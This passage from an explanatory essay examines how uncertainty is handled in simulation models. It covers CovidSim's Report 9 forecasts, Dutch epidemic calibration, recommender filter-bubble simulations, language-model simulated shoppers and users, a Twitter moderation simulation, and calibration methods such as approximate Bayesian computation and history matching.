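For the scenario in which Report 9 gave 8,700 deaths, Edeling and colleagues found a mean of almost twice as many. The distribution had a long tail, with unlikely outcomes reaching five to six times the published figure, or roughly 45,000 to 50,000 deaths. The published figure lay near the lower edge of the 68 percent interval. If that interval excludes equal shares of outcomes at both ends, about five in six outcomes had more than 8,700 deaths.

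The study's input ranges probably explain part of this gap. Report 9 assumed that sick people isolate after one day, but the middle of the study's range is two days, and slower isolation means more infections. The range for quarantine compliance has the opposite effect, because Report 9's 50 percent is its lowest value and higher compliance means fewer infections. The higher mean therefore depends on judgements about plausible ranges, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a corrected forecast.

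The distribution also left out uncertainty about the infection fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die, which was not among the final 19 inputs. Ferguson and colleagues put it at 0.9 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 0.4 to 1.4 percent. If deaths changed in proportion to this ratio and everything else stayed the same, this uncertainty alone would turn 8,700 deaths into a range of about 3,900 to 13,500.

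The second scenario had an R0 of 2.6 and much looser triggers, with distancing and closures starting at 400 weekly intensive-care cases and stopping at 300. A single run with the standard inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but other plausible inputs led to the same number in less than 200 days. That difference could matter a great deal to someone deciding how quickly to add hospital beds.

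Three inputs accounted for much of the spread in both scenarios: the latent period, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before sick people isolate. Their first-order Sobol indices, the shares of variance due to each input alone, summed to about 50 percent in the strict-trigger scenario and 67 percent in the loose-trigger one. The indices for all 19 inputs summed to just under 80 percent and about 90 percent, and interactions between inputs made up the rest. The latent period mattered most at the start of the epidemic. The other two inputs describe how people behave once the government acts, so nobody could have measured them in Britain before the measures began.

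### How much the model amplified uncertainty

Edeling and colleagues also wanted a measure that depended less on their choice of ranges. They used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and calculated

amplification ratio = average coefficient of variation of the output / average coefficient of variation of the inputs

The average in the numerator is over the time points at which the model outputs cumulative deaths, and the average in the denominator is over the 19 inputs.

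| | Strict triggers (60/15) | Loose triggers (400/300) |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Average variation of the inputs | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Average variation of predicted deaths | 0.610 | 0.387 |
| Amplification ratio | 3.13 | 1.99 |

An average uncertainty of about 20 percent in the inputs became about 60 percent in predicted deaths under strict triggers. The paper describes this as amplification of up to 300 percent, meaning the output's relative spread was three times that of the inputs.

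A very simple model can produce a ratio of three, so a ratio that high need not mean the program is defective. Multiplying eight independent inputs, each with a coefficient of variation of 0.195, gives a ratio of about 3.0. Averaging the same inputs gives about 0.35, because their errors partly cancel. In an epidemic, each round of infections multiplies the last, so some amplification is to be expected.

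The ratio is also a poor guide to which policy is safer. The strict triggers led to far fewer deaths but had the higher ratio, because their long tail was large compared with their small mean. Readers therefore also need the distribution of death counts.

### Why the wide band still missed

Edeling and colleagues then compared both distributions with recorded UK deaths. The strict-trigger distribution was clearly too low. The loose-trigger distribution, which they chose because its settings gave the highest predicted mortality, was closer but still did not describe the data well. In both, the epidemic took off too slowly.

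A third set of 3,000 runs, with triggers estimated from hospital data, hardly improved the fit. On 25 March, when all the British measures were in place, about 1,987 people a day were entering hospital and 12 percent of admissions went to intensive care, which suggested an "on" trigger of 238. A similar calculation for 13 May, when the stay-at-home order ended, gave an "off" trigger of 46.

The main problem was the parts of the scenario that all these runs shared or varied too little. Rice and colleagues found that CovidSim could track British deaths well with an R0 of about 3.0 to 3.5 and an earlier start to the epidemic. Report 9 had considered R0 values only up to 2.6. The effect of this difference grows quickly. Report 9 assumed an average of 6.5 days between one infection and the next, so four rounds take 26 days. With no immunity or control measures, one case leads to about 33 new cases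 in the fourth round if R0 is 2.4, 81 if it is 3.0 and 150 if it is 3.5.

The band did not cover these values partly because of a convention. Edeling and colleagues followed Report 9 in treating R0 as part of the scenario, though they say they could technically have included it among the parameters. Had they done so with a range up to 3.5, the same model would have produced a much wider band. The 95 percent interval for the strict triggers therefore applied only if R0 was exactly 2.4.

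The model's structure may also have contributed. CovidSim did not explicitly represent spread within hospitals and care homes, which was a significant part of the British epidemic. Ferguson lists care homes as an addition after Report 9. Varying the 19 inputs could not show how this omission affected the death count.

So the band showed only what CovidSim would predict if the scenario and the rules were right and 19 inputs were uncertain. A wide band can even do harm if its width leads readers to assume that it includes the important kinds of uncertainty.

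### What Report 9 had claimed

It would be unfair to call Report 9 a failed forecast because of this. Edeling and colleagues stress that its authors did not claim their settings would match the deaths of the coming months. The report's main message was that governments would need to combine several measures, and that doing nothing would be disastrous. Rice and colleagues also point out that the lockdown that followed was not one of the policies in the report.

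Ferguson makes the general case for this defence, arguing that nobody should treat scenario results as formal predictions. Forecasters predict what will happen, usually over a few weeks. Scenario modellers estimate what would happen if a government adopted a certain policy, and real policies rarely match the modelled ones exactly.

The policy message still holds under the wider distribution. Even if deaths under the four measures were six times the published figure, the total would be about 52,000, roughly a tenth of the 510,000 expected with no action. Many errors would also affect both sides of the comparison. For instance, a lower fatality ratio would reduce deaths with and without the measures.

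Single numbers are harder to defend when the policies being compared have closer forecasts. At the same R0 and "on" trigger, Report 9 forecast 12,000 deaths for a policy without household quarantine and 8,700 with it. Overlap between the two policies' distributions would not settle whether quarantine helps, because some inputs could raise deaths under both. The modeller would need to run both policies with the same inputs each time and report how often quarantine saved lives and how many it saved.

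The defence is weakest for claims that something will stay below a limit. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that with an R0 of 2.6, the suppression policies had to begin by the time there were 200 intensive-care cases a week to keep demand below Britain's surge capacity of about 5,000 beds. Their table gave a peak of 3,400 beds with all four measures in place, so a peak 47 percent higher would reach that capacity. Edeling and colleagues did not publish a distribution for beds, but the relative spread they found for deaths, 39 to 61 percent on average, suggests that an error of this size was quite possible.

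The report contains a warning about such margins. Its authors explain that they had ruled out mitigation only in the preceding few days, partly because new evidence from Italy and the UK had doubled the estimated demand for intensive care. In a short article for a wider readership, Edeling and Crommelin use bed capacity as their main example of why a model's output needs error bars. They add that they are not arguing against modelling and that CovidSim was useful in advising the government.

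### Many sets of inputs that fit the same deaths

Calibrating the model to the observed deaths after a miss like this may not show which assumptions are right, because different assumptions can fit the same deaths. The imagined video platform has the same problem, since it could match its viewing logs with either four short visits a day or two long ones. Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous given the current state*, measured the size of this problem for the first month of the Dutch epidemic.

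Their model simulated all 17 million inhabitants of the Netherlands, grouped by age and by where they lived and worked. It covered 27 February to 25 March 2020, before the effects of social distancing appeared in the hospital figures. They varied four things that nobody knew well:

- the probability that an infected person develops symptoms (four values)
- the fatality ratio (three versions)
- how often infection leads to immunity (four versions)
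- the probability that a contact passes on the virus (nine values)

This made 4 × 3 × 4 × 9 = 432 sets of inputs, and they averaged ten runs for each. They first kept the 121 sets that predicted between 602 and 2,139 deaths, a wide range because official counts missed some COVID-19 deaths. They then discarded sets whose predictions of daily admissions to intensive care were off by more than about 15 admissions a day, which left 18.

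These 18 sets differed in nearly everything the two tests did not measure. The share of the population infected by 12 March ranged from 2.0 to 5.0 percent (about 340,000 to 850,000 people). The share who would become immune as a result ranged from 0.2 to 5.2 percent. A government that believed the highest figure might expect immunity to slow the epidemic much sooner than one that believed the lowest.

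The disagreement about infections comes from a trade-off between inputs. In simplified form,

intensive-care admissions = infections × probability of symptoms × probability of intensive care given symptoms

Suppose 0.5 percent of people with symptoms need intensive care. Then 250,000 infections with an 80 percent chance of symptoms lead to 1,000 admissions, and so do 500,000 infections with a 40 percent chance. The admissions data therefore determine only the product of the number of infections and the chance of symptoms. In the Dutch model, parameter sets with a high probability of symptoms needed a low probability of transmission to fit the data, and vice versa.

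Immunity was hard to estimate for a different reason. Changing how often infection led to immunity made little difference to deaths or admissions over the four weeks, because only a few percent of people had caught the virus even once and hardly anyone could catch it again. The input would matter greatly a year later, but the calibration data contained almost no information about it. It would have ranked as unimportant in a sensitivity analysis of the first month, and a modeller might then have fixed it at a convenient value and used that value in a long-range forecast.

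Koenen and colleagues chose the cut-off for admissions by looking at plots, and some of the 18 sets fit better than others. The sets are also not equally probable, so the range of 2.0 to 5.0 percent is not a confidence interval. But the researchers held many other uncertain inputs fixed, such as the incubation period, and varying those too would have added more sets that fit.

Better data of the same kind helped somewhat. When they raised the lower limit on deaths by half and cut the upper limit by a third, ten sets remained, the highest estimate of infections fell to 3 percent, and the range for immunity narrowed to between 1.3 and 2.8 percent. Measuring one of the quantities in the product would resolve the trade-off more directly. Ferguson calls surveys that test people for infection or antibodies, regardless of symptoms, particularly valuable because recorded cases are only a fraction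 of infections.

Such a survey revealed a possible problem with CovidSim's good fit to British deaths. The version that Rice and colleagues fitted implied that about 10 percent of the population had caught the virus in the first wave, but antibody tests at the time found about 5 percent. The tests may have missed some past infections. Rice and colleagues also suggest that the virus may have been concentrated among people over 70, many of them in care homes, so that fewer infections caused the same number of deaths. The death curve alone cannot show which explanation is right, and the difference matters for policy. If the deaths came largely from care homes, protecting the residents would save more lives than a model without care homes could show.

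## Simulated recommendation and shopping: results that change with the metric and the simulated user

The CovidSim studies all counted deaths, but people who simulate recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, films or products someone sees, often study harms that have no standard measure. One is the filter bubble, in which a recommender shows people an ever narrower range of things that match what they already like. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) compared four simulations of filter bubbles. Two seemed to attribute the bubble to the recommender and two to the user, but the studies differed in so many ways that nobody could tell why their results disagreed.

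### Four simulations of filter bubbles

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes and a catalogue that grows by ten items at every step. Each user picks one item per step, favouring items they expect to like and items near the top of the recommended list. The recommender then retrains on those choices, which its own earlier lists have influenced. To measure homogenization, Chaney and colleagues paired up similar users and calculated the overlap between the items they had chosen, called the Jaccard index:

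J(u, v) = number of items both users chose / number of items at least one of them chose

They compared this overlap with what the same pairs would have under an ideal recommender that knows everyone's true tastes. With repeated retraining, every recommender except a random one raised the overlap above that level.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started from a million real film ratings by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, their program recommended films, simulated which one each person would accept, added it to that person's ratings and retrained the recommender. They defined homogenization as men's and women's ratings becoming more alike in their mix of genres. The difference shrank sharply under all three recommenders they tested. Men had supplied three quarters of the ratings, and women's profiles changed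 more than men's.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated a single user whose tastes change and measured how far the user's interests moved from their starting values. The user's interest in an item rises slightly after a click and falls slightly if the user sees the item and doesn't click. Interests drifted towards extremes under every recommender, even one that chose items at random, but much faster under some than others.

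Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, simulated users who find out how much they like an item only by trying it. They also learn something about similar items each time. The measure was the distance between consecutive choices on a ring of 200 items. Without recommendations, users who found something they liked stayed close to it, and the distance shrank over time. Recommendations reduced this narrowing.

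The studies differ in how they define items, recommendations and homogenization, as well as in how they model users. Winecoff and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that recommenders cause filter bubbles when users have fixed tastes, and that users cause them when they have biases of their own.

The choice of definition alone can reverse the answer. Suppose one user of the imagined video platform watches six cooking videos and another watches six football videos. After a change to the ranking rule, both watch the same three cooking videos and three football videos. Each user now watches a wider range, so the filter bubble seems to have weakened. But the overlap between the two users has risen from 0 to 1, the maximum level of homogenization.

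Aridor and colleagues found this pattern in their own model. They also found that the overlap between users was higher with recommendations than without. This result agrees with that of Chaney and colleagues, who used a similar metric.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found a similar split using the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. As simulated customers followed recommendations more often, each customer's purchases became more evenly spread. But under most of the seven recommenders, total purchases became more concentrated on a few popular categories. Even on a single metric, whether customers became more alike depended on the recommender. The overlap between customers rose by up to 110 percent with one recommender and fell by up to 33 percent with another.

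The word "diversity" can also mislead here, because Barlacchi and colleagues' index for individuals measures how evenly someone spreads purchases over the categories they have bought from. A customer who buys five times from each of two categories gets the best possible score. One who buys eleven times from one category and once from each of nine others scores worse, despite buying from five times as many categories.

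### A one-line change that reverses the result

Chaney and colleagues paired similar users based on the recommender's estimates of their tastes, so the pairs change whenever the recommender retrains. When Winecoff and colleagues rebuilt the simulation, they first assumed that the pairs were based on users' true tastes, a difference of one line in a program of hundreds of lines. Pairs based on true tastes would stay the same over time and across recommenders.

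The recommenders homogenized users more than the ideal one did when users were paired by estimated tastes. When users were paired by true tastes, two recommenders homogenized them less than the ideal one did: matrix factorization, which infers tastes from patterns in everyone's choices, and content filtering, which matches users to the attributes of items. Both results are averages over 400 trials.

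An invented example shows how this can happen. Ana and Ben have identical tastes, and so do Cleo and Dan. The ideal recommender gives Ana and Ben the same four videos, and Cleo and Dan a different four. A real recommender wrongly estimates that Ana resembles Cleo and Ben resembles Dan, so it gives Ana and Cleo the same four videos, and Ben and Dan a different four.

| Pairs | Overlap with the real recommender | Overlap with the ideal recommender | Difference |
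|---|---|---|---|
| Similar estimated tastes (Ana and Cleo, Ben and Dan) | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Similar true tastes (Ana and Ben, Cleo and Dan) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| All six possible pairs | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

The four people watch the same videos in every row. The first row tests whether people the recommender treats as similar behave more alike than they should, and the second tests whether people who really are similar behave alike. Winecoff and colleagues consider both definitions reasonable.

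Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, a method that doesn't depend on estimates of their tastes. Again, every recommender except the random one produced more overlap than the ideal. This supports their claim that recommenders homogenize the population as a whole, so the reversal mainly casts doubt on their claim about similar users.

The graphs for both versions show a band of one standard deviation around each line, but a reader couldn't infer either version's result from the other's band. In the notation q(θ, M, S, ω), the metric is part of M, while repeated trials vary only ω. Increasing the number of trials from the original study's ten to 400 makes the average about six times as precise, but it is still the average of whichever metric the programmer chose.

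Error bands do have a use here. In *T-RECS*, a separate paper describing its simulation software, the same research group (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) calls for confidence intervals on all simulation results. Without them, the group could not tell whether small differences between its graphs and the original ones came from chance or from differences in the programs. The published description left some details open, such as whether a new item stays in a user's list after the step in which it first appears, so the group tried many versions and kept the one whose results were closest to the original. The eventual match is therefore weaker evidence than a match on the first attempt would have been.

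### Language models as simulated users

In all these simulations, a formula determines what the user does. Some researchers now use a language model instead. They give it a written profile of a person, called a persona, and ask it to act as that person would.

Simulating people with large language models seems to answer an old complaint about agent-based models, that their simulated people are too simple. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed studies that do this and found that another old complaint still applied, that the models are poorly checked against reality. Many researchers relied entirely on whether the simulated behaviour looked believable. But a simulated shopper can give sensible reasons for every click and still buy things that real shoppers would not.

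Larooij and Törnberg judged that even the most rigorous studies did not provide adequate evidence of operational validity, meaning that a model's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose. They also argued that language models may make validation harder, because the models tend to exaggerate stereotypes of social groups and nobody can trace exactly why a model gave a particular answer. A model's training data may also include accounts of the event it is supposed to simulate, so it could reproduce the known outcome even if the simulated interactions did not cause it.

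The review classifies validation methods as external or internal, and as subjective or objective. External methods use outside evidence, while internal methods examine only the model. Asking people whether the behaviour looks human is external but subjective. A sensitivity analysis is objective but internal, so it can show that a result depends on a choice, but not which choice is right. Comparing the output with real data using a statistical test is both external and objective. Larooij and Törnberg searched the literature in March 2025, and at least one later study has made such a comparison.

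### More simulated shoppers, the same errors

In an A/B test, a shop shows two versions of its website to different visitors and compares what they do. In *SimGym*, Li, Malik and colleagues (2026) at the e-commerce company Shopify tried to predict the results of 50 real A/B tests of visual redesigns, each in a different online shop. They built personas from records of each shop's past visitors and had a language model browse both versions of the shop as these personas in a real web browser. The outcome was the change in the share of visits in which the shopper added something to the cart.

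The simulated change had the same direction as the real one in 77 percent of shops, with a 95 percent interval of 66 to 87 percent. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The correlation between the sizes of the simulated and real changes was 0.55, so the simulation accounted for about 30 percent of the variation between shops. The simulation is therefore more useful for choosing between two designs than for forecasting how much a redesign will change sales.

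Li and colleagues also tested how many simulated shoppers they needed, by repeatedly drawing samples of different sizes from one finished run. Directional agreement rose from 67 percent with 50 shoppers per shop to 73 percent with 300, then barely improved up to 700. (The 77 percent comes from averaging two full simulations with 600 shoppers each.)

The improvement stops because adding simulated shoppers reduces only the error due to chance. Suppose a redesign raises the real add-to-cart rate by 2 percentage points but would lower it by 1 point in a simulation with unlimited shoppers. If the rate is about 10 percent, a simulation with 100 shoppers on each version still shows an increase 41 percent of the time, by chance. With 10,000 shoppers on each version, it shows an increase only 1 percent of the time, so the larger simulation is more likely to get the direction wrong.

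As the number of shoppers grows, agreement settles at the share of shops in which the simulated population's average response has the right sign. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the real A/B tests, which also have a limited number of visitors and can show an effect in the wrong direction.

Changing the simulated shoppers often had a much larger effect than adding more of them:

| Version of the simulation | Directional agreement | 95% interval | Correlation |
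|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with screenshots | 77% | 66 to 87% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, text only | 70% | 58 to 82% | 0.49 |
| GPT-OSS, text only | 59% | 47 to 71% | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without the buyer's profile | 44% | 32 to 56% | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without memory of earlier pages | 42% | 30 to 54% | 0.00 |

The last two versions do no better than guessing. Without memory, many shoppers got stuck revisiting the same pages. Nobody would propose using a version without memory, so its failure is weak evidence about how uncertain the full version's forecasts are. The choice of language model is a more realistic source of doubt. With text only, changing the model changed agreement by 11 points, nearly twice the gain from increasing the number of shoppers from 50 to 300, although the intervals overlap considerably because there were only 50 shops.

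The results also apply to a fairly narrow case. Li and colleagues chose shops with plenty of traffic and clear visual changes, and left out those where a promotion or price change might have affected sales. They measured agreement only for visitors who browse lightly, the largest group apart from those who leave immediately.

### The same personas, different answers

Many companies want to simulate users because they have no real test results to compare with. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve such projects. One was for a marketplace where customers pay a stranger to inspect a flat or a used car, check a supplier or a purchase, or collect a document. The team simulated 1,000 customers and 1,000 workers and ran the whole study twice with the same personas, once with the language model GPT-5.6-Sol and once with GPT-5.6-Luna.

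The price estimates came from comparing the most that customers said they would pay with the least that workers would accept, after a 10 percent commission. Across all five services, the estimate was $85 with Sol and $70 with Luna. For the same customer and service, the two models chose the same price from a list of ten only 27 percent of the time, but they were within one step of each other 72 percent of the time.

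The models disagreed far more about how many people might need the services. Sol rated every service relevant to at least 97 percent of the personas, while Luna rated document collection relevant to only 31 percent. With 1,000 respondents, the 95 percent interval for Luna's figure would be about 28 to 34 percent, far below Sol's. A revenue estimate multiplies price by the share of buyers, so it compounds the disagreements about both. If everyone who found document collection relevant bought it once, at $65 with Sol and $48 with Luna, revenue per persona would be about $63 with Sol and $15 with Luna.

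Other conclusions stayed the same when the model changed. More than 90 percent of customers in both runs named distrust of the worker as the main obstacle, and almost nobody named the price. The company could reasonably test ways of vetting workers first. But two closely related models may make the same mistakes, and Zhu and colleagues say that agreement between models does not measure the gap between simulated and real users.

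Their study of a contract for accounting services shows how misleading a precise interval can be. With GPT-5.6-Sol, revised terms raised the share of simulated clients willing to sign, possibly after minor changes, by 28.5 percentage points (95 percent interval 24.1 to 32.9). With Claude Opus 5 and the same 400 personas, the increase was 9.25 points (6.4 to 12.1). The revision raised willingness to sign with both models, but the intervals don't overlap, because each reflects variation between personas with the language model held fixed.

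In a workplace survey, switching models changed the answers more than asking the same model again did. The researchers gave the same questionnaire to 32 personas three times with each of two older models. On a five-point scale, repeated answers differed by an average of 0.19 points for one model and 0.47 for the other, while answers from different models differed by 0.75.

The direction of an effect can also change with the model that plays the user. One test simulated conversations with a car's navigation assistant and compared users who volunteer their preferences with users who wait to be asked. When the task was to add a breakfast stop while avoiding toll roads, volunteering the preference changed the success rate by +4, −36 or +14 points, depending on which of three models played the user. When the task was to cancel a stop, volunteering helped with all three. A developer who tried only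 one model could not tell which of these results depended on the choice of model.

### What a report of structural sensitivity would contain

A developer can make this kind of dependence visible by changing the metric, the user model (the rules or instructions for how simulated people behave) and the base model (the language model that plays them), and publishing each result. Suppose the imagined video platform now uses a language model to play its users, and the company wants to claim that a new ranking rule is safer than the old one. With invented numbers, the report might contain:

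| Version | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original simulation: harmful views per 10,000 | 18 | 12 |
| Different metric: share of users who watch a harmful video | 6% | 9% |
| Different user model, in which people send videos to friends: harmful views per 10,000 | 31 | 24 |
| Different base model: harmful views per 10,000 | 9 | 8 |

The new rule leads to fewer harmful views in every version that counts views, so the claim that it reduces harmful views has some support. A claim that it exposes fewer people to harmful videos would be false. The new rule's rate varies from 8 to 24, so the company should not present 12 as a forecast without more evidence. A promise to stay below 20 fails once people can share videos.

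Each number should still have its own interval from repeated runs. The range from 8 to 24 is not a confidence interval because the three versions are not a random sample, and the true rate may lie outside it. The company should also choose the alternatives before seeing their results, or it could quietly leave out the inconvenient ones.

Testing combinations also matters, because sharing might have a larger effect with one base model than with another. Three metrics, three user models and three base models give 27 results but need only nine sets of runs, because a program can calculate every metric from the same saved logs. Replaying real chats, as OpenAI does, reduces the need for simulated users but still requires a choice of metric.

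Data from real users can justify giving some versions less weight. Li and colleagues had reason to prefer the version with 77 percent agreement to the one with 59 percent because they could check both against real A/B tests. The company with the inspection marketplace had no such data, so it had no good reason to plan around $85 instead of $70.

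## A content moderation simulation fitted to Twitter data

*If It Looks Like a User* (Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues, 2026) fits a simulation to almost a year of Twitter activity, whereas the inspection marketplace had no records of real customers to check its simulation against. The paper uses the Twitter simulation to study how much a platform gains by banning the accounts that spread the most low-quality content. Analysts usually estimate that gain by deleting those accounts from an old dataset and measuring what is left. This ignores how the remaining users would have behaved after the ban, which a simulation can include.

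### How SimSoM works

The simulation is an extension of SimSoM, which Truong, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics*, built to study how fake accounts manipulate social media. Each agent is an account that follows some of the others. When an account is active, it either posts a new message or reshares one from its feed, which holds a limited number of recent messages from the accounts it follows. The probability that it picks a particular message is proportional to

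appeal × engagement × recency

Engagement is how often the accounts an agent follows have shared the message, and recency falls the longer the message stays in the feed. Each message's quality is separate from its appeal, so a gripping false story can be shared more than a dull but accurate one.

Truong and colleagues tested a range of inputs instead of fitting them to one dataset of posts. For example, they varied the probability that a genuine account follows any given fake one from 0.01 to 10 percent. At 10 percent, the average quality of what people saw fell to less than half its level without fake accounts. Varying inputs this way shows what would happen under each assumption, but not which assumption is true of a real platform.

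Verdolotti and colleagues wanted inputs that matched a real platform, and they also changed some of the rules. In their version, feeds include trending posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and users who share very good or very bad content prefer to reshare content of similar quality.

### Fitting activity and quality

The data came from VaccinItaly, a collection of Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines from December 2020 to November 2021. It contains 819,952 posts and reshares by 74,234 users. To measure quality, the researchers used NewsGuard's reliability ratings of the websites that tweets linked to. They counted content as low quality if it scored below 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

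Of the eight inputs that control activity, four set how the average number of actions per day varies between users, and four set how activity rises and falls over time. The researchers chose all eight with an evolutionary optimiser called CMA-ES. It draws a batch of candidate settings from a bell-shaped distribution, scores each one, moves and reshapes the distribution towards the better candidates, and repeats. The score combined errors in the percentiles of user activity, in daily totals, and in how closely activity on one day resembled activity on the days before. With the fitted values, the median user acts once or twice in 306 days, while the most active 0.5% of users each act more than 200 times.

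To fit content quality, the researchers tried 5,040 combinations of inputs and kept the one with the smallest error. In that combination, 18 percent of users share content with an average quality of 0.14, and the other 82 percent average 0.84.

They then ran the fitted simulation 50 times, each time on a new network of 90,000 accounts. About 17,000 of these accounts never acted, which left roughly as many active users as in the real data.

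| | Twitter data | Simulation (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Total actions | 819,952 | 973,539 ± 73,558 |
| Share of actions that are new posts | 54.7% | 57.7% ± 1.1 |
| Median actions per user | 1.0 | 2.98 ± 0.14 |
| 90th percentile of actions per user | 14.0 | 21.5 ± 1.2 |
| Median time from a post to its first reshare | 0.1 hours | 4.9 hours ± 0.2 |

The simulation's mix of posts and reshares is close to that in the Twitter data, and average content quality differs by less than one point on a 100-point scale. But the median simulated user is three times as active as the median real user, and the first reshare typically comes after almost five hours in the simulation, compared with about six minutes on Twitter.

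Verdolotti and colleagues attribute the slow reshares to the simulation's schedule, which does not let users react to a post within the same time step. This probably matters little for an outcome averaged over days. They say the activity gap arises because the simulation records everything users do, while the real dataset contains only tweets that matched certain keywords. This explanation is less convincing, because they fitted the simulation to those tweets and chose the network size to match the number of recorded users.

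The standard deviations in the table don't show how large these errors are. The real median is 14 standard deviations below the simulated median, so hardly any run would come near it.

### Deleting accounts and banning them

The researchers compared four ways of choosing which accounts to ban. The TASH-Index is similar to the h-index for scientists' citations, but gives recent activity more weight. A random forest combines several features of each account's behaviour. Repost Count is the number of reshares of low-quality content, and Coordination Centrality identifies accounts that reshare the same things as many others.

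For this experiment, they generated 30 networks of 50,000 accounts and tested every method on each one. On day 186 of 306, they picked the five accounts each method ranked highest. For the static estimate, they let the run finish without a ban and then deleted what those accounts had done after day 186. For the live estimate, they silenced the five accounts on day 186, removed their content from all feeds and let the other accounts continue. The outcome was the average daily share of activity that involved low-quality content, and the table gives its fall in percentage points.

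| Method | Static estimate | Live estimate | Overestimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASH-Index | 7.5 | 5.9 | 1.6 (0.9 to 2.4) |
| Random forest | 7.4 | 6.6 | 0.9 (0.2 to 1.6) |
| Repost Count | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 (−0.8 to 0.9) |
| Coordination Centrality | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.2 (−1.2 to 1.1) |

In the live runs, the fall was about 21 percent smaller than the static estimate for the TASH-Index and 12 percent smaller for the random forest. The evidence for the random forest difference is weaker, with a p-value of 0.050. The other two methods picked accounts whose removal made little difference, so there was little effect to overestimate.

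Verdolotti and colleagues attribute the gap to compensating reshares. Suppose users make 100 low-quality reshares a day, and 40 of them are of posts by the banned accounts. Deleting those leaves 60. In a live run, the people who would have made those 40 reshares share other posts from their feeds instead. If 15 of these replacements are also low quality, 75 low-quality reshares remain, so the ban cuts the total by 25 percent instead of 40 percent.

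The gap between the static estimate and the live ban depends heavily on the metric. The researchers also counted the links between accounts along which low-quality content travelled. For the TASH-Index, the static estimate was a 36 percent reduction in these links, but the live ban reduced them by only 11 percent. The static estimate was more than three times the live result, whereas for the share of activity it was about 27 percent too high.

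Some of the compensation follows from the simulation's rules. The simulation draws each user's daily number of actions regardless of what is in their feed, so a banned account's followers keep sharing as much as before. Real followers might lose interest or move to another platform, in which case the static estimate would be closer to the truth.

The Twitter data cannot settle this, because they contain no experiment in which Twitter banned these accounts. Before the simulated experiment, the researchers did compare the simulation with the real data by deleting highly ranked accounts from both and measuring how much low-quality resharing remained. The results matched well for all four methods, which is good evidence that the simulation concentrates influence realistically. However, this comparison tests only the static calculation.

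### What the intervals leave out

The paper reports two kinds of spread. For activity over time, it shows a band from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the 50 runs, which it describes as variation between runs. The real series stays inside the band almost throughout, but this is a fairly easy test to pass, since a simulation with more erratic runs would have a wider band. The simulation includes no outside news, and real activity departed clearly from the typical run around days 80 to 130, when news such as the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine set off bursts of tweets.

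The intervals in the table of bans show the uncertainty in the average overestimate across 30 networks, and are much narrower than the range of results for single networks. For the TASH-Index, an interval of 0.9 to 2.4 points from 30 networks implies a standard deviation of about 2.1 points between networks. If the results are roughly normally distributed, the static estimate was too low in about one network in five. Verdolotti and colleagues call static evaluation an upper bound on the effect of a live ban, but this holds only on average and may not hold for a platform's single network.

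Both kinds of spread come from runs that use different networks and random numbers but the same fitted values for activity and quality. Network size differs only between the two experiments. The strength of users' preference for content like their own is also fixed at a single value, though it could strongly affect how much low-quality content replaces that of the banned accounts. In the notation q(θ, M, S, ω), the intervals reflect variation in ω but not in θ.

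An optimiser encourages this because it returns one answer. As with the Dutch epidemic model, other inputs may fit almost as well but lead to different forecasts. The grid search had already given an error for each of the 5,040 quality settings, so the researchers could have repeated the ban experiment with a few dozen of the best.

### Keeping every setting that fits

Approximate Bayesian computation and history matching are methods for finding all the settings that fit well enough. *Calibrating Agent-Based Models using Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (McCulloch, Ge and colleagues, 2022) describes both and recommends using them together.

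In the simplest form of approximate Bayesian computation, the modeller draws a setting from the range considered plausible beforehand, runs the simulation, and keeps the setting if its error is below a tolerance. After many draws, the kept settings approximate the distribution π(θ | y), and the modeller can run a forecast from each of them. A tolerance close to zero rejects nearly every setting, and one that is too loose accepts settings that fit badly, so modellers often start with a loose tolerance and tighten it in later rounds.

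History matching instead rules out settings that are too far from the data. For each setting, the modeller calculates an implausibility:

I = d² / (V_o + V_s + V_m)

Here d is the difference between the simulated and observed values, V_o is the variance due to observation errors, V_s is the variance between runs of the same setting, and V_m is an allowance for errors in the model. The modeller discards settings with a high I, samples new ones from the remaining region, re-estimates the variances and repeats until the region stops shrinking. This procedure doesn't assign probabilities to the surviving settings, so McCulloch and colleagues then apply approximate Bayesian computation to them.

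They discard a setting if I is 3 or more, citing a rule that at least 95 percent of outcomes lie within three standard deviations. But I is a squared distance, and three standard deviations corresponds to a cut-off of 9, so their cut-off is much stricter than the rule implies.

The Twitter simulation's median is 2.98 actions per user, which is 1.98 above the real median, and the standard deviation between runs is 0.14. With no allowance for errors in the model or the data, the formula gives an I of about 200. To bring I below 3, the modeller would have to allow for errors with a standard deviation of about 1.1 actions, which is larger than the real median. Reporting this allowance would show readers how far the simulation is from the data on this measure.

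### How the forecast widens

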